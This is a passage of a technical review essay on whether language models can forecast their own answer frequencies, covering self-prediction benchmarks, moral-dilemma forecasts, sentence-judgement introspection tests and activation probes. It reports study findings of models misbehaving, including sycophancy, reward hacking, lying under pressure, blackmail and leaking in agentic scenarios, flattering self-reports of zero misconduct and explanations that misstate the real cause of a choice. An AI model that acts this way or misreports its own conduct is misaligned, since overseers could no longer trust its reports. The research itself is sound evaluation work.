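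Noisy measurement may at least partly explain the models' low scores. In their main comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues took only one answer per prompt and generally set the temperature to zero. With one answer, the measured rate of a feature can only be 0 or 1. If the feature really appears in 80% of runs, a perfect forecast of 0.8 would score only 0.84 on average. The comparison mainly tests whether a model can guess what a particular reply will contain, not whether it knows how often its replies vary.

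Zeng and colleagues also report how far each model beats the best constant guess, which they call skill. On a scale where 0 is no better than that guess and 1 is the maximum, the highest average skill across nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour was 0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1. This average overstates how well the models predict frequencies, because much of it comes from two tasks: predicting a whole reply and editing a prompt so that the answer changes. Both have a baseline of zero, so any success at them counts in full as skill.

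A tenth task comes closest to asking for the token distribution itself. It shows the model a multiple-choice question and asks for either the difference in probability between its two likeliest answers or the name of its second choice. Zeng and colleagues could run it only on seven open models whose probabilities they could read. Including it lowered every model's average skill, by between 0.008 and 0.040. The task makes up a tenth of the new average, so a model whose average fell by 0.040 scored 0.4 lower on this task than its average on the other nine. No model averaged above 0.147, so at least one must have done considerably worse than a constant guess on this task, although replies in the wrong format also lower a model's score.

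In several of the published failures, the model predicts the reply it would consider sensible. Zeng and colleagues took an arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 623 and added a note with a slightly wrong figure that leads to 622. Asked beforehand whether the note would change their answers, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 all predicted that it wouldn't. They gave nearly identical reasons, saying they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem. GPT-5.5 then followed the note in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Opus's prediction was mostly right, since it followed the note in only three.

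### Moral dilemmas

The most favourable result comes from a test of whether a model can predict where its own reasoning will lead. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept those on which three judge models disagreed substantially. For each dilemma they compare three pairs of probabilities:

- The target, $p$, comes from ten runs in which the model reasons in writing and then gives a probability for each action. Naphade and colleagues average these ten pairs.
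- The forecast, $p'$, comes from ten runs in which the model must predict its eventual choice without reasoning first.
- The immediate judgement, $p^*$, is the model's answer to the dilemma itself, also without reasoning. Naphade and colleagues call it the "gut" distribution.

Naphade and colleagues then compare the KL divergence of the forecast from the target, $D(p\,\|\,p')$, with that of the immediate judgement, $D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. This comparison controls for a shortcut. If a model's immediate judgement usually matches its considered view, it could predict its choice by just answering the dilemma, and its forecast would then be no closer to the target than its immediate judgement. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer on average. They conclude that the model has access to the outcome of its reasoning before it reasons.

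This is better evidence of self-prediction than anything in the other experiments, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict how often it would choose each action. The target is an average of the probabilities the model gives after reasoning, and nobody counted which actions it would take. Suppose the model ends every run by giving action A a probability of 60%. A forecast of 60% then matches the target exactly. But if the model always took the likelier action, it would choose A every time, and the same forecast would be 40 percentage points too low.

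GPT-5.2's forecasts could also be closer to the target simply because the words "predict your eventual choice" make them more cautious. KL divergence penalises false certainty heavily. With a target of 60% for A, an immediate judgement of 95% has a divergence of about 0.56 nats, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.02. A model could give that 50% forecast for every dilemma without using any information about its own reasoning. Comparing the forecasts with a constant 50%, or checking whether they rise and fall with the target across dilemmas, would help to distinguish self-prediction from general caution.

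Naphade and colleagues also had models predict each other, and found that models generally predicted themselves better than the others predicted them (p = 0.021). That figure pools the dilemmas with three other tasks:

- predicting a particular word in the model's reply
- working out which of five wordings of a question produced a given reply
- guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the model

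The scores by task suggest that self-prediction has its largest advantage on the dilemmas, where it scored 68.7%. The ten named models averaged 62.5% there, apparently when predicting one another. On identifying the wording, self-prediction scored lower, at 39.1% against 43.4%.

A model could predict its own answers to dilemmas better than other models do without having self-knowledge. The outside models here, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' tests, had no training on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so each may have simply given its own opinion of the dilemma. A model's quick opinion is probably closer to its own considered opinion than another model's quick opinion is.

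### Differences between kinds of question

The errors depend on the kind of question. On factual questions, when Qwen2.5 72B misjudged the spread of its answers, it usually described them as more varied than they were. On the shopping task, GPT-4o predicted a nearly even chance of choosing a brand that it would choose almost every time at equal prices. In the coding example, Opus 4.7 was instead far too confident that it would write conventional code. Neither a general tendency to hedge nor general overconfidence can explain all three errors.

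Models may make these errors because they answer an easier question than the one about their own behaviour. For a factual question, they can list the answers that might be true. For a choice between two similar brands of nappies, they can give roughly even odds because that sounds reasonable, and for code they can usually predict a conventional solution. This works when the model behaves as the facts or conventions would suggest, but not when its behaviour is idiosyncratic. The dilemmas may be easier because a model that recognises the strongest considerations on each side can guess what conclusion a longer discussion of them would reach.

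But the experiments also use different models and scores, and only Zeng and colleagues mention repeated sampling in the question. The dilemma task is the only one that compares stated probabilities with other stated probabilities, so a habit of giving moderate numbers would affect both the forecast and the target. In the shopping study, the same habit counts as an error because Sun and Zhang compare the stated numbers with counted choices. Researchers could test whether GPT-5.2's forecasts also hold for its choices by having it reason about each dilemma and pick one action several hundred times.

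## Whether these predictions are about the model itself or about AI models in general

If a model predicts its own behaviour by working out what a sensible reply would be, its predictions should fit other models about as well as they fit the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested this across a wide range of behaviour, using the comparison described above with AI agents in general. They also checked whose behaviour the answers matched.

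### Nine tests and fifteen ways to predict them

The nine tests measure how often a model does the following:

- treats applicants differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans (DiscrimEval)
- answers exam questions correctly (Capability)
- drops a correct answer when the user objects (Sycophancy)
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points (Reward hacking)
- lies under pressure (MASK)
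- uses a forbidden tool under mounting pressure (PropensityBench)
- breaks an airline's rules for a customer who keeps pushing, or hands that customer over to a human (two tests from τ²-bench)
- resorts to blackmail, leaks documents or lets someone die in scenarios that threaten its goals (Agentic misalignment)

Six of the twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning.

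In the sycophancy test, the model answers 20 questions in each exam subject, and after each correct answer a user insists that a different option is right. If the model gets 16 high-school chemistry questions right and then gives up 4 of those answers, its measured switching rate for chemistry is 25%. Blandfort and Pawar then ask the model to predict this rate. In the simplest version, it reads only a description of the situation. In the most informative version, it sees each question with the user's objection and gives a probability of switching for each one, and they average the probabilities. They then calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across 23 subjects.

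For Llama 3.3 70B, the description alone produced a prediction of 0% for every subject. When the exact questions were included, the predictions correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.20. The average measured rate of the other models correlated with it more strongly, at +0.37.

Fifteen methods of prediction went through this procedure. Four use only a description, three add the model's measured rates in other conditions, and four show the exact test material. Two run the model on newly written scenarios of the same kind, and two rely entirely on other models' behaviour or self-reports. These are the main results, averaged over models and tests:

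| Information | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
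| Exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody (a simple average) | +0.53 |

More information improves the predictions, but asking the model about itself does not. Asking it about the exact questions reached +0.24, and the gap between that and +0.28 is small enough to be chance (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.03). Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of a model's own record than the model itself did. Running the model on newly written scenarios reached only +0.14, well below +0.24, so scenarios that resemble the test are a poor substitute for the actual prompts.

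### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The +0.35 for other models' self-predictions is less damaging than it looks because it partly reflects averaging. Errors in several forecasts tend to cancel out, so the average of many models' forecasts can be more accurate than a model's own, even if no single one of them is. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. Here, answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with that of other models, a difference close to zero.

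A model could answer the question about "AI agents in general" by working out what it would do itself, so it could get equal scores on the two questions even if it had some self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in their development data. When they asked models to predict another named model's exam accuracy, the answers correlated at +0.28 with the answering model's own accuracy and at only +0.21 with the named model's. Models apparently start to answer a question when they read it, and this affects their forecasts about other models as well as themselves. But the effect was small, and on the held-out test data the self-advantage for exam accuracy fell to 0.03.

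They also had each of the six smaller models read the measured record of every other one. If a model had knowledge of its own to combine with a record, it should predict better from its own record than from another model's. Predictions from a model's own record correlated with behaviour at +0.24 and predictions from other models' records at +0.25, so the models showed no such advantage.

### Favourable bias

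Asking about "you" changes the answers, mostly in the model's favour. On the six tests where a high rate means bad behaviour, models that read only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For models given the exact test material, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

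Self-reports can be more flattering than general answers and still be closer to the measured rates. On reward hacking, self-reports from a description were on average 2 points too low, while general answers were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, self-reports were 42 points too low and general answers 35 points too low. Over all nine tests, the average absolute error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for general answers. Asking the general question therefore removes much of the bias toward flattering answers but does little to improve accuracy.

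The wording of the replies suggests why the two questions produce different numbers. A model asked about itself often states a policy, such as "I would not", and gives exactly 0. It is then reporting its intended distribution instead of its predicted one, which is what it was asked for. The same model asked about AI agents in general estimates a frequency. In 27% of paired answers to the same test item, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher number for AI agents, while the reverse happened in 3%.

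Models might have accurate information about their rates but not report it when the behaviour sounds embarrassing. How embarrassing it sounds clearly affects the answers. A small Gemini model's predicted rate of reward hacking dropped from 75% to 0% once the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points. To test whether more accurate predictions lay behind such answers, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. A model reads a list of actions and gives only the number it would take, so it never has to admit to a particular one. The researcher then compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive action. On four tests with the smaller models, rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour, so asking indirectly did not produce accurate predictions.

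### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models report on themselves more accurately than smaller models. On the four tests with short text answers where they could compare the groups, self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations only 0.02 higher than those from the smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. With the exact questions, the averages were +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones.

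Where reasoning helped, it improved predictions about AI agents in general at least as much as predictions about the model itself. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's correlation by 0.06 for predictions about itself and by 0.26 for predictions about AI agents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 0.19 and 0.28, while for Claude Sonnet 5 both correlations fell slightly. One would expect this if reasoning improves a model's understanding of the test questions rather than its knowledge of itself.

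The best-behaved models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never misbehaved in 20 runs of each of the 24 variants of the blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction scenarios. A prediction of 0% is exactly right for these models, but a correlation can't be calculated because the rates don't vary.

### Where a null result means little

Only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy is specific to one model, so predicting exam accuracy gives a model little chance to show self-knowledge. The share is about 10% for reward hacking, so equal scores on that test are also weak evidence about self-knowledge.

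The share is much higher for the airline rule-breaking test, at about 97%, but a null result there is still weak evidence. The final test had only seven conditions, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The model also sees only the opening of a conversation that can run to 40 steps, so it might fail because it can't predict what the customer will do.

DiscrimEval is the most informative case because about 76% of its reliable variation is specific to one model, it has 33 conditions, and each decision is a simple yes or no that the model can see in full. Predictions about the model itself and about AI agents in general both reached +0.26. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that on this test, self-predictions based on the exact questions contained some information that other models' average behaviour did not, with a partial correlation of +0.15. They found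 the same on the sycophancy test, at +0.21. This information could come from a small amount of self-knowledge, or from details of the questions that any careful reader would notice.

### Judgements about sentences

Blandfort and Pawar compare models that differ in many ways at once. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Song, Hu and Mahowald, adds a tighter control by comparing nearly identical models. It also uses a target much closer to the token distribution, the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences.

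The experiment uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's own preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ comes directly from the network:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers then ask the model which sentence is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies, and calculate the same kind of difference from the probabilities of those replies. They present the sentences in both orders and average the results, because models may favour one position. If a model can access its own probabilities, its judgements should track them better than those of another model, even a very similar one.

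Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They started with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The most telling comparison was between versions of the OLMo 2 models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's judgements tracked another version's probabilities about as well as its own. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and by just 0.03.

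A second experiment asked models which of two words better continues a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right answer, so a model's judgements can't match its probabilities there merely because both are correct. As in the first experiment, a model's judgements tracked another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and models had no extra advantage with their own probabilities.

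This is strong evidence that a model's judgments about language don't come from reading its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence about self-prediction, because "Which sentence is better English?" is about English rather than the model. A model that answered it perfectly would ignore any quirks in its own probabilities. The experiment also included no specially trained models and no large closed ones.

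Song and colleagues found a similar result with sampling temperature. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models reading the same sentences. However, as with exam accuracy, the models had little private information to use, because the sampler applies temperature outside the network and the text may be their only evidence.

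### Evidence for a self-advantage

In other comparisons, models do predict themselves better than other models predict them. Naphade and colleagues found an overall self-advantage in untrained models, as described above, and Binder and colleagues found one after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes the idea behind these comparisons as the hypothesis that models, with suitable prompting, have privileged access to their own workings.

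The most careful test without special training comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model makes a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, the value of the explanation is

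$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
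| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by about 2 to 4 points, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The Gemma result matters most because the Gemma models don't reason before they answer, whereas a reasoning model might simply repeat what it wrote in its reasoning.

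The advantage is real but small, since a substitute explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without help, 3 points on this scale amount to less than one extra correct guess in a hundred. Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection also applies. The substitutes came only from other model families, and an explanation from a near-identical model might have worked just as well.

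*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal processing did so better than other models trained on the same task, including more capable ones. However, models were also better at describing another model when the two were more similar.

### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of what a model can predict about itself is also true of other models, and only a small remainder may be specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues' figure of nine-tenths and Blandfort and Pawar's near-identical correlations of +0.27 and +0.25 are both compatible with this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that the remainder arises because a model has access to its own learned concepts, which helps it model itself without any special mechanism for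 observing its own processing.

The size of the remainder probably depends on what the model has to predict. Mayne and colleagues test single answers, while Blandfort and Pawar test rates over many situations. Two models can both get 70% of chemistry questions right but miss different ones, and only a test of single answers can detect that difference. The network can also begin to compute a single answer when it reads the question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it doesn't represent a rate across situations in the same way, because the rate depends on what the model would do in many contexts that it isn't currently processing. In long interactions, prediction is also difficult because the model has to predict other people's moves.

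Models' explanations are less useful for predicting their behaviour when that behaviour is embarrassing. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations gave 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes diagnoses but only 6% on moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Its explanation was respectable but inaccurate, much like the zeros that models report for their own misconduct.

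Asking for a ranking instead of a number partly avoids this problem. On PropensityBench, where every model's self-report was 0%, asking in which of two situations it would be more likely to misbehave produced a correlation of +0.21. But the question about AI agents in general reached +0.26 on the same test, so the information in the rankings may not be about the model itself.

None of the positive results shows that a model can predict how often it gives each answer. Mayne and colleagues sampled one answer per question, so they tested which answer a model gives, not how often. A model could have a real advantage in predicting its most likely answer and still be unable to predict whether it gives that answer in 60% or 95% of runs.

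### Privileged access and second-order representation

Even a large self-advantage would not be enough to show that models introspect in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. They also require what they call second-order computation, which means the report must come from a state whose content is about another internal state.

Their argument starts from the fact that everything a language model does uses its internal states. A model uses its internal activity to classify a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. They compare introspection to what a reflective program does. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The accuracy of a report doesn't show which kind of process produced it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity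 exceeds a threshold could be very reliable without representing the model's state as a state of the model.

Singh and colleagues revisited an earlier experiment in which models detected that researchers had inserted a concept directly into their internal activity. They added a condition in which they left the model's internals unchanged and only told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported tampering here too. When they offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, it still performed near chance. The model seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what had happened inside it.

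Self-simulation alone doesn't meet this standard. Singh and colleagues would want further evidence, such as an internal signal that the model uses as information about its own processing, for instance to hedge or control its behaviour. They acknowledge that other philosophical accounts are easier to satisfy, including one on which people infer their own mental states in the same way they infer other people's. The causal definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* is even more permissive, and an accurate self-simulated forecast would meet it.

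Like the thermometer reading described earlier, a forecast can be useful without meeting the stricter standard. Suppose a typical model says "heads" in 80% of runs and a particular model says it in 94%. A forecast based on general knowledge of AI models would be 14 points too low for this model. Accurate self-simulation would remove that error, and the forecast would be no more accurate if the model also represented its own states as such. Once the model has written "I say heads 94% of the time" in its reasoning, it can use that number as it would use one supplied by a user.

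## How a network could compute its own answer probabilities

A model could use at least four methods to estimate that it answers "heads" 94% of the time. It could internally simulate how it would answer. It could recall information about itself from training. It could reason from general information about AI models. Or, if it has the tools, it could run the prompt many times and count the answers. These methods fail in different cases, so a model's errors give some evidence about which one it uses.

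### Four routes to a forecast

In each forward pass, a language model runs the text through a stack of layers and produces probabilities for the next token. If a model simulates itself inside a single pass, its forecasts should be best for short answers with no reasoning before them, because one pass determines those answers. The forecasts should also be accurate for odd habits that no other model shares, and they should shift when a small change to the prompt shifts the model's behaviour. They should become less accurate the more the answer depends on text that the model hasn't written yet.

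A model can recall only what its training data contained. Most text in that data about the habits of language models describes earlier models, although developers can later train a model on records of its own behaviour. A recalled figure should be right for well-known prompts such as coin flips, but useless for prompts that nobody has written about. It should also stay the same when the wording of a prompt changes slightly, and it goes out of date when further training changes the model.

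Forecasts that come from general knowledge should fit other models as well as they fit the model that made them, which is roughly what Blandfort and Pawar found. These forecasts should fail where one model differs from the rest.

Real sampling is the only one of the four methods whose accuracy doesn't depend on the subject. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model send prompts to its own API, the interface through which programs query it. The calls show what the model would have decided under a different prompt, which models overwhelmingly fail to estimate unaided. With enough runs, the remaining errors come from differences between the test calls and the real one, such as a different temperature or a missing part of the prompt. Trial answers that a model writes one after another in its reasoning wouldn't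 replace separate runs, because they aren't independent. Kirchhof and colleagues' models described their answers better after reading samples of them, and those samples came from separate runs.

### Obstacles to self-simulation

A universal Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can run any Turing machine from its description, including itself. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that language models have no equivalent ability and must estimate their own behaviour internally. The models it tested predicted their own outputs poorly. Some of the difficulty comes from how the network processes a question about itself.

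Suppose a model reads the prompt "Call heads or tails". Its forward pass at the last token produces probabilities for the reply, say 0.94 for "heads" and 0.06 for "tails". When the prompt is instead "If someone told you to call heads or tails, how often would you say heads?", the pass at the last token produces probabilities for the digits of a percentage. To answer correctly by self-simulation, the network would have to compute the 0.94 in its middle layers, as if it had read only the first prompt, and have enough layers left to convert it into the digits of "94".

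The network processes the coin prompt where it appears inside the longer question. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each token use intermediate results from earlier tokens, so some of that work is available when the model writes its forecast. But the most likely token after a quoted instruction is a comma or a closing quotation mark, and predicting that token doesn't require calculating the odds of "heads". *The Self-Execution Benchmark* describes the opposite error, in which models miss the request for a prediction and simply reply to the quoted message.

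Asking the model for the odds after it has answered doesn't solve the problem. After the sampler draws a token, software looks up the list of numbers that represents it, called its embedding, and gives the network that list as the next input (*N-GRPO*, 2026). The embedding of "heads" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.94 or 0.51. Standard systems discard the distribution the token came from, but *Mixture of Inputs* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes blending it with the drawn token to form the next input, which requires no retraining.

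Language models keep the intermediate results from earlier tokens and can make some use of them. In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researcher forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. When the researcher also inserted the concept of bread into the network's activity before the reply, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer evidently depended on some trace of its earlier state as well as on the text. However, a trace of the word a model was about to say contains much less information than the probability of each alternative, and the paper describes such introspective abilities as highly unreliable.

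Reasoning models face a further obstacle because their answer probabilities are a sum over all the chains of reasoning they might write, and one pass produces the probabilities for a single token of a single chain. There might be a shortcut if every chain led to the same answer, but small differences in wording can affect the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports single tokens after which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went suddenly from low to high confidence in a final answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small DeepSeek model deciding whether to comply with a questionable request. The model complied in 70% of runs when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from ten runs, so the difference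 could easily be chance. If such effects are real, a model predicting its decision in advance would have to account for openings it hasn't chosen yet.

### What probes find before the answer

A network may still have information about its later answers. Researchers look for it with probes, small prediction models whose only input is the network's activations (the numbers passed between its layers). They record the activations and what the network went on to do, train a probe on these pairs, and test it on new prompts.

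Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly before choosing an answer. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it predicted the eventual choice better than chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets. It predicted the choice correctly 88% of the time on ARC, a set of science questions. Ashok and May also tried limiting the probe to predictions with enough confidence to be right about 90% of the time on held-out questions. With this limit, it made predictions for an average of 37% of the questions.

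In the same study, the probe did slightly worse when the model wrote longer outputs, as one would expect if later text can change the answer. Probes trained to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong did little better than chance. The activations seem to carry the answer the model favours, which doesn't help predict whether that answer is wrong.

These experiments recorded one answer per question, so they measured which answer a model gives but not how often it gives it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) come much closer to measuring an output distribution. They gave Llama 2 7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations for each series. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so the first token doesn't determine how long the number will be. They tested whether probes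 on the activations at the end of the series, before the first digit, could predict the mean, median and several quantiles of the sampled numbers. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the samples fall.

The predicted quantiles were accurate. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained 90.5% to 91.3%, depending on the scale of the numbers, and intervals meant to contain half contained 48% to 53%. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the average continuation with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series.

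Much of what a probe learns is specific to its training data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained probes on real-world series and tested them on other series from the same collections, the probes' 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. Coverage fell to 82.1% on collections the probe had never seen, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

Kortukov and colleagues tried to predict how often a reasoning model's chain of reasoning would end in a given behaviour, such as refusing a request or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. They stopped each chain after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from there, and trained a probe to predict the behaviour's rate across those ten completions from the activations at that sentence. The rate is worth predicting because between 23% and 88% of the prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, led to different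 outcomes in different runs.

The probes were off by 20 to 30 percentage points on average on multiple-choice questions, and typically by 10 to 20 on free-form tasks. In every case they were more accurate than always guessing the average rate. Some of the error comes from the labels, which are rates measured over ten runs. Even a perfect forecast of an even split would miss the measured rate by about 12 points on average. The probes did better at the simpler task of predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not, and were right 64% to 91% of the time.

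A probe of this kind might only detect hints of the behaviour in text already written. To check, Kortukov and colleagues trained another probe on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour has already appeared. This probe was much worse at predicting outcomes from earlier sentences, so the network represents future behaviour differently from behaviour that has already happened. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report tentative causal evidence in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* The more uncertain a model's outcome was at some point in its reasoning, the more easily they could steer the model by altering its activations there.

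### From a probe to a report

A probe may be able to decode a model's answer distribution from its activations even if the model has no access to that distribution and could not report it. One reason is that the probe may compute part of the distribution itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible sources of a signal that a probe can decode: the network may represent facts about the task, it may have worked out the consequences of each option, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer from other information.

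A probe could predict the spread of a network's continuations of a number series even if the network never represented that spread. The activations have to encode the series, and a jagged series probably leads to more varied continuations than a smooth one. A probe trained on tens of thousands of examples could learn that relationship. The control that Singh and colleagues proposed for other tests would help here too. If an equally large probe trained on only the raw numbers did just as well, the activations would have added nothing. Piskorz and colleagues compared against simple guesses, which are much easier to beat than such a probe.

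Even if the network does represent the spread, the probe has advantages over a model asked for a forecast. The probe learned from many measured distributions which patterns of activation go with which frequencies. Ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn how to put those patterns into words. The probe also reads activations from the original prompt, whereas the model has to answer a question about that prompt, which may not produce the same activations.

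In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes that predicted several features of a reply from the prompt alone, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story. They also asked the models to estimate how many tokens their answers would take, and the probes predicted length far more accurately. The estimates of models without chat training had almost no rank correlation with the real lengths, even after worked examples, and most chat models did only slightly better.

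Trouble expressing length in tokens can't alone explain a rank correlation near zero, because a high rank correlation only requires longer estimates for longer replies. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

A language model can store some judgements about its own output and report them later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that when a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, it forms a representation of confidence while writing the answer, before any request for a rating, and retrieves it later. This representation contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. However, this confidence is a judgement of how well the answer fits the question, and it becomes available only once the answer exists. A model can be confident in an answer that it would give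 in only half of its runs, for example when two different answers are both acceptable.

### Inside Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues also looked for the mechanism of self-prediction. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes the moral dilemmas described earlier, and they added two experiments on open models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

In one of these, Naphade and colleagues studied how a model could learn to predict itself without any training on self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary labels, drawn from a set of 50, as the first or second word. They then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and limited the model's possible outputs to the 50 labels. The trained model tended to name the label it had learned to produce. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to predict itself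 as a by-product, because what it learns to say in response to a prompt carries over to questions about that prompt.

This is a plausible way to get short forecasts right, but it doesn't require self-knowledge. Training has tied each question to a label, and the model may produce that label whenever the question appears, regardless of the surrounding instructions. Limiting the output to the 50 labels makes this more likely. One could test it by asking the trained model what a different model's first word would be. If it named the same label, it would only be giving its usual answer. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can predict frequencies. To test that, researchers would have to train the model to use one label 70% of the time and another 30%, then ask it for the percentages.

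In the other experiment, Naphade and colleagues tried to find out why GPT-5.2's forecasts on the dilemmas were good. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.2, so the researchers examined Qwen3-32B instead. They compared a direct run, in which the model judges the dilemma immediately, with a forecasting run, in which it predicts what it will conclude after reasoning.

They traced the model's preference through the network with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion step to the state at an earlier layer. This gives a provisional logit for each token, and the difference

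$$\Delta_\ell = z_\ell(A) - z_\ell(B)$$

measures how far the state at layer $\ell$ favours action A over action B. In the example they show, the two runs diverge at layer 60, close to the end of the network.

Attention at that layer also differed. The last token's attention weight on itself was 0.059 in the direct run and 0.008 in the forecasting run, where attention was spread more widely over the text. Across all dilemmas, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was on average 0.53 higher in the forecasting run. Naphade and colleagues call this attention diffusion and suggest that it leads to broader consideration of the dilemma, similar to the effect of written reasoning. To test whether it affects the answer, they replaced the direct run's attention pattern with the forecasting run's. This reproduced 23.9% of the shift in preference between the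 two runs.

The intervention is good evidence that the attention change contributes to the different answer, though about three-quarters of the shift has some other source. It is weak evidence about self-prediction, because the shift is the difference between the answers to two prompts, and the experiment doesn't establish that the attention change moves the answer closer to what the model would conclude after reasoning. Spreading attention over more of the dilemma might simply produce a more moderate answer, which would fit the suspicion that the forecasts do well because they are cautious. The forecasting prompt is also longer, and attention tends to be more spread out over longer prompts. Even a complete account of this shift would explain only a lean towards A or B, and not how a network could arrive at a frequency such as "70% of runs".

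### The sampler as a separate unknown

A network that knew its own token probabilities exactly could still misjudge how often its answers come out, because it can't see the sampler settings. Suppose the answer is a single token with two possibilities, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives them probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. At temperature $T$, the softmax formula makes the first one's probability

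$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

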